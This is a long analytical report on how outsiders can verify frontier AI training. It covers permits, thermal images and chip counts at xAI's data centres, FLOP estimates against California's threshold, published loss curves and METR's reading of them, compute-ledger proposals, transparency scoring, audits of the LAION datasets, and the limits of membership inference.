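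An analyst relying on permits alone would have found no turbines at Colossus 1 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. There were no permits in 2024 because officials classified the turbines as temporary and read the rules as letting them run for up to 364 days without one. Nobody had to file an application, so a records request would have found nothing. Bowker and Star describe the same effect in disease statistics, where a condition without a category does not appear in the tables.

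The case is also a warning about Epoch's data. Epoch infers most of its chip counts from power, but *Largest AI Data Center* notes that Colossus 1 and 2 are exceptions because their owner disclosed the types and numbers of chips. Epoch is therefore more confident in its figures for those two sites. An owner has good information about its own chips but may have reasons to overstate or understate what it has, and thermal images can't test that disclosure as directly as they tested the mayor's claim.

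### Southaven and the courts

xAI generates power for Colossus 2 in Southaven, Mississippi, a few minutes' drive from the data centre. As Scientific American puts it, the gas burns in Mississippi and the electricity crosses to Tennessee. An image of the data centre alone would therefore miss most of its power supply. The first public sign of the plant was its noise, which neighbours began to complain about in November 2025.

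Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that the non-profit newsroom's thermal drone recorded 15 of 27 turbines running at the plant in late January 2026. Public records showed that the company had used 18 since November. The figures are consistent because the drone filmed for minutes and the records covered months. By the same reasoning, the 33 hot turbines in Memphis are the minimum number xAI used there.

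By the summer, documents were a better source than images. In a letter to Musk, Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, uses lawsuit exhibits to trace the plant's growth. In August 2025 xAI's consultant told the state regulator of a plan for 16 temporary turbines. There were at least 27 by early January, 57 by May and 60 in June. By the company's account, they could generate at least 1,445 MW. Reuters used emails between the consultant and the regulator to count 59, two of them at an unidentified location, according to The Next Web's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*. None of these counts includes the 41 permanent turbines that Mississippi permitted in March.

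The exhibits come from a Clean Air Act case that the NAACP brought against xAI in April 2026. The company has a real defence. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines would be exempt because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than a year. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took the opposite view in a January 2026 rule, though it has since said it is considering "regulatory flexibilities" for portable units.

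In June the Justice Department tried to have the case dismissed. According to a statement supporting the motions, quoted in Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), the US military relied on a government version of Grok and had used it in attacks on Iran. The statement was an interested party's argument for keeping the turbines on, but it also gave outsiders some information about what the data centres were for, which they could not have learned by counting turbines.

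Judge Debra Brown refused the government's request on 19 October and xAI's motion to dismiss on 30 October. She accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" the company of its position, but held that this position did not bind the court and that the turbines are not "mobile sources". Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) stresses that the ruling lets the case continue but does not decide whether xAI broke the law. The company has asked a federal appeals court to pause the proceedings.

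The turbines provide a rough check on Epoch's estimate that the computers at Colossus 2 use 946 MW. For companies outside the largest cloud providers, Epoch assumes that a site's total power is 1.4 times its IT power, which would be about 1,320 MW here. The turbines' capacity is 1,445 MW, slightly more than that. The comparison is only approximate because a plant needs some turbines in reserve and the site may also take power from the grid.

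### From megawatts to a training run

Once an outsider has a figure for the number of chips, a short formula gives the computing work that a training run could have used:

training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieves. It is always well below 100 per cent because chips wait for data from one another and engineers restart the run after faults.

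Take an imaginary data centre with 100 MW of IT power. If each chip needs 1.4 kW, including its share of the servers and network, the site holds about 71,000 chips. Suppose that each can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, that utilisation is 35 per cent and that training takes 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. The total is about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Satellite images establish neither the utilisation nor the length of the run, and other plausible values change the answer a good deal:

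| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 25% | 35% | 45% |
| Length of training | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 0.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁶ |

The range extends both above and below 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in SB 53, California's frontier AI law. Two analysts could therefore start from the same 71,000 chips and reasonably disagree about whether the law covers the model.

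The table also treats the 100 MW as exact. If it could be off by a factor of 1.4 either way, the range widens to between 0.7 and 4.7 × 10²⁶. The number format matters too. A speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second is roughly what an H100 reaches with 16-bit numbers, but Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, which the same chip processes about twice as fast. At the same utilisation, every result in the table would then double, and even the lowest would be over the threshold.

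A larger problem is that all these figures are calculated as if every chip worked on one model. Epoch AI notes that companies may use the same data centre to experiment on models, train them and serve them to customers. If half the chips in the example were answering users' questions, the middle estimate would fall to just under 10²⁶. Neither satellite images of the fans nor power readings would reveal this split. These sites typically draw 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity on average, but that figure can't be used to work out which jobs the chips were doing.

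An auditor also cannot identify a model from the total. At six FLOP per parameter per token, 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to train a trillion-parameter model on 32 trillion tokens, a model half that size on twice as many tokens, or several smaller models one after another.

The calculation reveals little about training runs at the largest sites. On Epoch's figures, Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a day and a half at 35 per cent utilisation. It could clearly have trained a model above the threshold, but its capacity doesn't show which version of Grok it trained or how much of the site the training used.

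Physical evidence is better at setting an upper limit. With the chips in the example, a site of less than 30 MW would stay below 10²⁶ FLOP even at 45 per cent utilisation for 120 days. If the developer had no other chips, an outsider could rule out a larger training run without its help, but in practice it is very hard to be sure that there are no others.

### Hidden, scattered and rented chips

Some data centres are hard to recognise from above. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Amazon presumably chose the design for ordinary engineering reasons, but a company that wanted to hide chips could copy it. Epoch AI expects such buildings to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space. In China, substations are often inside buildings, which removes one of the usual clues. In many places, local authorities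 don't put permits online.

Small sites are even easier to overlook. Epoch acknowledges that its database could be missing many data centres under 100 MW, and that together these might hold a significant share of the world's AI chips. A site of 30 or 40 MW would attract little attention, but on the assumptions above it could reach the legal threshold in about four months.

Developers can also divide a training run among several campuses, in which case the figure for any one campus is too low. It can be too high as well, because Epoch counts buildings as one data centre if they have the same chip owner or operator and are close together, with about 10 kilometres as a rule of thumb. Epoch warns that a network may not connect these buildings, so their combined chip count can make several smaller machines look like one huge one.

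Renting makes it harder to connect chips with a developer. OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns in Abilene, and Anthropic uses Amazon's in New Carlisle. Those arrangements are public, but Epoch says it often doesn't know who uses a data centre or how much of it they use. A developer may also rent out its own computing power. City News Service mentions a deal in which Google leases computing power from SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Counting all of an owner's chips towards its own models could therefore credit it with a competitor's work.

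ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power without something like a "Know Your Customer" scheme, which would require sellers and cloud companies to check who their customers are. These checks could identify data centre tenants that satellite images cannot identify. To learn which model a tenant trained, a regulator would still need the tenant's account of how it used the chips.

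## What companies publish about training

Some developers have begun to publish accounts of their training. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well its models since GPT-3.5 had learned to predict text, and Anthropic published similar figures in December. Two researchers have proposed that companies log every job their chips run and publish a summary. Since 2023 a university project has graded developers on how much they disclose. Most of this information comes from records that the company keeps, so outsiders have to ask what the company left out.

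### Thirteen models and a private codebase

OpenAI's figures describe pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Engineers measure success by the loss, which is lower when the predictions are better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The engineers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do the same for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

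loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is why OpenAI calls the loss "log-perplexity". A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, lists some of the results. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732. If these are averages per token, the geometric mean probability of the correct token rose from 40 per cent to 47 and then 48 per cent.

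*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, explains the decision to publish. Pachocki wants developers to use loss as a shared measure for "pacing", which means deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. Companies would agree on limits and not train past each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki admits that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", which is a reason to think they contain real information. But OpenAI also chose the measure, the test text and the models on the chart, and it published the figures to support its own proposal.

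### How METR reached a factor of seven

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used the chart to estimate a rate of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots the losses against the models' release dates and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year before the break in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. By this fit, the loss fell by roughly 0.12 in the nine months to November, more than it fell between 2022 and the break. METR left the unreleased model out of the fit.

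The factor depends on how one draws the lines. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, gives METR's range as four to ten. Even a factor of four would be a large change, but the steeper line covers only nine months. Release dates also only roughly show when OpenAI trained each model, because a company can hold a finished model back or release two in quick succession.

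A change in the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, could also distort the comparison. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to cut the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to guess. The loss per token could therefore rise even if the model had improved. Without a correction, the early decline would look too shallow and the factor of seven would be too high. But the switch came in 2024, so it can't explain why the loss fell in 2026.

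The cause of the fall is also disputed. A faster pace could mean that AI systems are now speeding up the research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous forum user, offers a less dramatic explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in much the same terms. gw doesn't claim that the explanation is definitely true, only that METR should have treated it as the default.

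Anthropic's figures provide a rough test, since a company that had not stalled should show a smaller jump. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, a drop of 0.029 in 14 months. By November an internal model had reached 0.225, a further drop of 0.025 in seven months, or about 1.7 times the earlier pace. Most of the difference in pace disappears if one counts only released models, the best of which is at 0.237.

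Techkoll reports that METR also found a less clear acceleration at Anthropic and thinks part of the contrast may come from how flat OpenAI's curve was before 2026. This fits the idea that OpenAI was catching up, but the support is limited because the companies used different test texts, and a gain on one text may not be the same size on another.

### What a loss curve leaves out

After pretraining, developers teach a model to solve problems and behave as an assistant through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Loss doesn't measure the gains from this stage. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief scientist (Kaplan, 2026), lists this as one of three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The table uses values 机器之心 reports for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which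 combines the results of many benchmarks.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.5.

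Kaplan has an interest here too, since Anthropic wants any agreement on pacing to include capability scores. But outsiders have found something similar in models that anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models, correcting for their different tokenizers. Among models with the same loss, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent of the rate at which the best open models were improving (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to closed models.

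OpenAI's test text was code, which recent models train on more heavily, so the test might exaggerate their progress. Ivanov found that using web pages instead made little difference to the result.

OpenAI's chart also omits the computing power used to train each model. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training FLOP. Such a plot would help show whether OpenAI had found better methods or used more computing power.

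Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable at the time, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, and often far less. According to 机器之心, McCandlish added that people usually overestimate the figure. An estimate based on the size of a data centre could easily be too high. McCandlish's statement is more informative than any count of cooling fans, but he doesn't specify which models were below the threshold or by how much.

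### Who could check the loss figures

Ivanov published the code for the open-model study and offers the data on request, so a sceptic can repeat the measurement. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this for its chart, because it would take the private code sample and the base models (the models as they were after pretraining), and neither is public. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small. An auditor would also want to know when OpenAI's engineers wrote that code and whether they had help from AI, since later models might predict text written by an earlier model more easily.

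With the right access, an assessor could easily check this by choosing fresh text, running it through each base model and seeing whether the curve keeps its shape. The assessor would also need a list of every large pretraining run, including the failures, to find out whether OpenAI had left any off the chart. OpenAI now lets some embedded assessors use checkpoints, source code and training data, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but their first assignments concern alignment and safeguards.

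Checks on loss figures will matter more if loss becomes subject to a legal or voluntary limit, because developers, who now have reasons to make their loss look low, would then have reasons to make it look high. Kaplan's post, as 机器之心 summarises it, argues that this would cost them almost nothing. Customers pay for a useful product and never see its pretraining loss.

Companies can also quickly change what they treat as confidential. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic had given METR a high level of access but, according to the assessment, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspected that the full version contained Anthropic's loss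 figures, though he had no inside information. Anthropic published its loss curve a month later.

METR negotiated the right to say that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on them. Its report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. OpenAI's chart does not come with a similar table.

### A ledger of chip time

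Neither loss figures nor satellite images show how a company divides its chips among research, training and customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers keep a database of everything their chips do, measured in GPU-hours (one graphics chip working for one hour), and publish the share that goes to each use about every two weeks.

Each entry would record the type of work, who ordered it, which chips it used and when. Entries for research jobs would also include the code, the datasets and links to any other jobs or AI agents the job started. Entries for custom
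requests would record the model, the number of tokens and whether the company later trains on the exchange. In the proposal's sample entry, a user called "mchen" runs a script named train.py for 96,000 GPU-hours. Star urged researchers to study boring records like these.

To add up hours from different chips, the company then converts them into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. The conversion rate it chooses can change the result. Suppose a company uses new chips for a million hours of research and H100s for a million hours of serving customers. If it counts each new chip as two H100s, research takes 67 per cent of its compute. If it counts each as three, the share is 75 per cent. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these rates.

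The hardest step is separating work on "capabilities" from other work. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. That includes experimenting on algorithms, producing and filtering training data, training models, and using models internally for any of these purposes. In their invented example of a company that is not slowing down, capabilities research takes 64 per cent of compute. Another 2 per cent serves customer traffic that the company trains on, and 19 per cent serves other customer traffic. Idle chips account for 7 per cent, and misuse filters and other research take 4 per cent each. In a second example, where the company does slow down, capabilities work falls to 20 per cent.

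Dean and Larsen admit they cannot give a crisp definition, and many projects are hard to classify. For example, a better method for detecting errors in a model's reasoning could make the model safer and also help engineers train a stronger one. Bowker and Star's doctors and administrators disagreed over billing codes because each group had something to gain from the categories. An AI company under a limit would have much more to gain, and its own staff and software would classify the projects first.

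As a safeguard, each report would describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in that group were mislabelled, the chance of drawing at least one mislabelled project in 30 independent draws would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. If only a fiftieth were mislabelled, the chance would be about 45 per cent. The sample should therefore reveal large-scale mislabelling if the company describes the projects honestly and in enough detail for readers to recognise it.

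A third party would audit the figures. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company could mislabel work or do it on chips outside the accounts. They argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried hard to evade the rules. That figure is an estimate for a proposed system and still needs to be tested inside a company.

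An error of 6 per cent matters little when measuring a company's priorities, but it could hide a lot of computing. If it means 6 per cent of all compute, a developer with a million H100-equivalents could conceal 60,000 of them. Under the same assumptions as the middle estimate for the imaginary data centre, these could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. By McCandlish's account, that is more than most of this year's Claude models needed. The hidden chips would contribute less to a company's research as a whole, which also uses a lot of compute for experiments.

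Physical evidence could help here. The hours in the ledger have to account for all the company's chips, so estimating the number of chips from satellite images and permits might reveal a whole data centre missing from the accounts, though it could not confirm the total to within 6 per cent.

Dean and Larsen want companies to report where false statements are punishable, first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and later in something like financial accounts. They think executives who faced liability would check the numbers more carefully themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already gives a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, and Anthropic plans to let embedded assessors monitor such figures. The snapshot gives the public new information, but without access to the logs, readers have to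 trust that Anthropic sorted the compute into the right categories.

### Scoring what developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on questions that outsiders wrote. For the first edition, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) drew up 100 yes-or-no indicators and gave each developer a point for every one that its public information satisfied. Thirty-two indicators covered the resources that go into a model, 33 the model itself, and 35 its distribution and use. The compute indicators covered how much computation the training took, what hardware it ran on and who owned that hardware. The data indicators covered where the data came from and how the developer filtered it. Another indicator, on deployment, was whether the developer published a log of changes to the model, which would help a user who gets worse answers than last week check whether the model had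 changed.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, found that companies' average transparency score had dropped to about 40. The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, when the researchers asked companies to submit reports and some released information for the first time. In 2025, companies were least open about their training data, their training compute, and how people use their models after release and the effects of that use. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

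The 2025 edition added indicators on how developers acquire data and monitor use, and it included xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time, so the fall does not mean that every company became more secretive. Measuring the change in openness would require comparing the same companies on unchanged indicators.

A company earns a point for answering a question, even if the answer is wrong. A developer that published a false FLOP figure would score higher on that indicator than one that published nothing. A low total also does not mean that outsiders know nothing about a company, as xAI's disclosure of its Memphis chips shows.

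The index is better at exposing selective disclosure, because the companies don't choose the questions. OpenAI could publish a loss curve without mentioning training compute, and a reader might not notice the omission. The index scores a fixed list of indicators, so the same omission would lose the company a point. An auditor who can demand documents could start with the questions a company left blank, then ask for the underlying records on a sample of those it answered.

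## Auditing an open training set and testing a closed one

Developers disclose so little about their training data that the most thorough audits have examined datasets anyone could download, above all LAION-5B. This dataset is a list of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, each with the text that accompanied the image. LAION, a German non-profit, compiled it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of it. Auditors could look up what LAION-5B contained, but outsiders studying a closed model have to infer its training data from its outputs, using statistical tests that are easy to misread.

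### What auditors found in LAION-5B

The audits began with a smaller predecessor, LAION-400M. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane and Prabhu (2021) found pornography, images of rape and racist slurs among its 400 million pairs. At the time, many developers thought that the good examples in a large enough dataset would outweigh the bad ones.

*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a larger dataset contained a smaller share of hateful captions. The researchers ran samples of 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B through a program trained to detect misogyny and racism. The program flagged 0.298 per cent of the captions sampled from the smaller dataset and 0.344 per cent of those from the larger one. At the latter rate, it would flag about eight million captions across the whole English part of LAION-5B.

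The difference is too large to be sampling error. One possible cause is that LAION had relaxed the filter that checks whether a caption fits its image. The figure of eight million is less certain, because it depends on what the program classifies as hateful. The program gave a score of 0.90 out of 1 to a headline claiming that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which some readers might classify differently. Such errors would affect both datasets, so they matter less for the comparison.

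The audit also found that the software that produced LAION's safety labels checked only the image, so a harmless picture with a caption about sexual violence could be labeled safe.

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes a search for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Thiel took links that LAION's own software had marked as unsafe and sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that matches images to known abuse images by their digital fingerprints. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can view such material, then checked the matches. The researchers did not view any of it, according to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.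 They also searched for images similar to the confirmed ones. They found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations validated 1,008, according to 404 Media.

LAION withdrew both datasets in December 2023. In August 2024 it reissued the larger one as Re-LAION-5B (LAION, 2024), with 5.5 billion pairs, in two versions that differ in how much other sexual content they leave out. Before the reissue, it compared fingerprints of all the images in the dataset with lists of known abuse images from child protection organisations, and removed 2,236 matching links, including Stanford's 1,008. It had computed the fingerprints in early 2023 to guard against tampering.

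This was a useful check on Thiel's count, because Thiel had started with links already marked as unsafe, while LAION could compare every link. The two results have the same order of magnitude. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links are probably dead, but that bound covers only images the child protection organisations already knew about.

LAION could correct the dataset but not the models that others had already trained on it. The Stanford report recommended that companies stop distributing such models where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) relays a report that Runway, one of the companies behind Stable Diffusion, had removed version 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Nobody had shown how much these images contributed to the model's ability to produce abusive pictures, and the contribution would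 be hard to measure because they accounted for only about a thousand of 5.8 billion links. The case for removing the links holds regardless, because the material is illegal and harms the children in it.

### Two audits from 2025

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues audited CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B with 12.8 billion image-text pairs. They downloaded a random 0.1 per cent of it and used software to read any text inside the images and flag possible personal information. They then checked the flagged items by hand, because the software often mistook random digits for identity or account numbers.

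Each confirmed item in the sample represents about a thousand in the full dataset, so Hong and colleagues estimate that CommonPool contains at least 136,000 images of résumés. Its creators had supplied a tool to blur faces, but the tool missed at least 100 million of them. The team also found credit card and passport numbers. People had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions more than two million times. But companies seldom name their training data, so Hong and colleagues could not tell whether any well-known commercial model had been trained on CommonPool.

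Random sampling finds common problems but often misses rare ones. A 0.1 per cent sample of LAION-5B would contain, on average, one of the 1,008 links that outside organisations validated, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. Thiel had to search specifically for these links to find them.

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) tried to show that the contents of a dataset explain what a model does, which neither Hong nor Thiel had tried to do. They used software to find nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M's images and label each person's apparent gender. They then took about 2,300 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", and calculated how often the images showed women when the caption contained each word.

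They compared these shares with the behaviour of Stable Diffusion and of versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M. CLIP measures how well a text fits an image. They asked Stable Diffusion for 100 pictures of each kind of person, and words that appeared mostly with men in the data also tended to produce pictures of men. A straight line fitted to the data accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in the models' gender bias between words. The results for race were inconclusive, partly because too few of the words appeared with people who were not white.

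This is much stronger evidence about the data layer than a list of its contents, because it links a measured property of the data to a measured property of the models. But it is still a correlation, and most large collections of web images probably share LAION's stereotypes, so a model trained on a different collection might fit the line nearly as well. To find out whether the data caused the bias, someone would have to rebalance the images, retrain the model and see whether the bias changed. Girrbach and colleagues did not do this because it would have meant training CLIP from scratch.

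### Testing whether a model saw a text

Outsiders cannot search a closed model's training data, but an author who suspects that a developer used their book can try membership inference, which tests whether a particular text was in the training set. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) presented an early version of the method for systems that sort data into categories, including some that customers had trained through Google's and Amazon's online services.

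With language models, the simplest test uses the loss, the same measure that OpenAI published for its own code. A model usually predicts a text a little better if it has trained on it, so the auditor flags every text whose loss is below a chosen threshold. The auditor needs the probability the model gave to each token, which not every API endpoint provides. Some texts, such as a list of consecutive numbers, are also easy for any model to predict. More advanced tests therefore estimate how unusual the loss would be for a model that had not trained on the text.

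Two rates describe how good a test is:

true positive rate = flagged texts that the developer used ÷ all texts it used

false positive rate = flagged texts that the developer did not use ÷ all texts it did not use

A test with a false positive rate of 1 per cent can still be wrong about most of the texts it flags. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 texts, and the developer trained on 1,000 of them. If the test catches 5 per cent of those 1,000, it correctly flags 50 and misses 950. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 9,000, which is 90 texts. Only 50 of the 140 flags, or about 36 per cent, are right.

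The result depends heavily on how many of the texts the developer used, which is usually what the auditor wants to find out:

| Texts used, out of 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 250 | 50 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| 100 | 5 | 99 | 5% |

The signal is weak in large language models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that larger models train on more data in fewer passes, so each text has less effect on the model. Some researchers therefore test a whole collection at once and add up the weak signals from its texts.

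If the developer had used none of the 10,000 texts, the auditor would expect about 100 false flags, give or take 10 or so. A total of 140 would be very unlikely, so the auditor could reasonably conclude that the developer had used some of the texts, without knowing which. That conclusion depends on the false positive rate being 1 per cent. If it were 1.4 per cent, the auditor would expect 140 flags even if the developer had used none of the texts.

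### Why the false positive rate is hard to know

To measure the false positive rate, an auditor needs texts that the developer certainly didn't use. Several research teams used texts published after the developer stopped collecting data and reported good results, but their tests may have detected the difference in date. For a model trained on data from before 2023, an article from 2016 would have a lower loss than one about an event in 2023, even if the developer had used neither, because many of the names and events in the older article appear elsewhere in the training data. Differences in topic or style can also make a test seem more accurate than it is.

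*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that better tests would not solve this problem. To convince a judge that a developer trained a model on one of its articles, a newspaper has to show that the model's low loss on the article would be very unlikely if the developer had left it out. The proper comparison is with models trained the same way on the same data, minus the article. The newspaper doesn't know the data or the training method, and it could not afford to train the models if it did.

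Researchers have tried substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues find fault with each. One is to compare articles published just before data collection ended with articles published just after, so that the two groups hardly differ in content. But the official end date may be wrong, and the developer may have last collected articles from a given newspaper a year earlier, in which case the "before" articles weren't in the data either. The method also can't be used for older articles.

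Another substitute is to compare a published text with unpublished drafts of it. But even if the drafts were equally good, publication leads other people to write about the published version on the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had chosen Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still predict "Harry Potter" more easily, because it would have trained on encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan fiction about him. The test would wrongly indicate that the developer had used the books.

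Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests also often flag items that closely resemble training data but were not part of it. They imagine an auditor presenting such a test in court, where the company could discredit it by running the test on similar items the company had never used.

These arguments are convincing about legal proof. Zhang and colleagues accept that membership inference is useful where researchers control the training data, for example to measure how well a privacy safeguard works. A journalist or regulator could also use a weak test to decide which texts to ask about first, as long as nobody treats a positive result as proof that a text was in the training data.

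*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), by a team led from Google DeepMind, showed how well membership inference works under nearly ideal conditions. The team trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters, each on a random half of a pool of web texts. For any text, they could therefore compare models trained on it with models that were not, which is the comparison Zhang and colleagues say outsiders can't make.

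The test's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen unused one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. For models trained in the usual way, with a single pass through the data, the score never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. The score rose when a model saw each text more than once. Training one small model on half the data twice, instead of all of it once, raised the score from 0.620 to 0.744.

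For one model, Hayes and colleagues found that 713 of the 1,000 texts their test ranked as most likely to be training data were in fact training data, compared with the 500 expected from guessing. This is a real signal, but half of the texts in the pool were training data. If only a tenth had been, training data would have made up only about 22 per cent of the texts above the same cut-off. An outsider testing a frontier model would also lack the training data and the thousands of comparison models that Hayes and colleagues had.

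### Planted strings and recited books

Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that avoid the problem. The first is a random string that the publisher plants in its own pages. A newspaper might generate 1,000 random strings, choose one by lot, hide it in the code of a web page and keep the other 999 secret. When a new model comes out, the newspaper measures the model's loss on all 1,000. If the model has never seen the planted string, that string is no more likely than any other to be near the bottom of the list, so

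false positive rate ≤ k ÷ N

where N is the number of strings and k is the lowest rank that counts as a hit. With 1,000 strings, the chance that the planted one is among the ten with the lowest loss is at most 1 per cent. The newspaper doesn't need to know anything about how the developer trained the model, because the newspaper made the random choice itself.

The string has to be meaningless, so that nobody copies or discusses it. The publisher has to plant it before the developer collects the page, so the method doesn't work for anything a developer has already used. A negative result shows little, because the developer's software may delete hidden code as junk and keep the article.

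The second kind of evidence, a watermark, is harder to strip out because it is in the prose. The publisher uses software to choose words from a secret, random list slightly more often than a writer normally would, then checks whether the model also uses those words more often. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected a watermark when only 5 per cent of the training text contained it. One publisher could hardly supply that share of a frontier model's pretraining data, though it might for a smaller, specialised dataset.

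The third is verbatim recall, in which the model reproduces a long passage from a short prompt. A model is very unlikely to produce several hundred words of a particular book by chance, because a sentence can have many plausible continuations. Zhang and colleagues recommend long, unpredictable passages and prompts that don't contain the answer.

*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models. It recovered 95.8 per cent of one book almost word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From the same model it recovered at least 94 per cent of two books still in copyright and two in the public domain. But the study tried eleven copyrighted books in all, and most of its experiments recovered 10 per cent or less.

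A model that recites nearly a whole novel must have learned from its text, and no comparison set is needed to show this. The low figures for the other books don't show that the developers left them out, because the models may have trained on them without memorising them, or a filter may have blocked the output. Hayes and colleagues found the same limitation in their experiment. None of the 713 training texts that their test correctly identified was practical to extract, and the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success.

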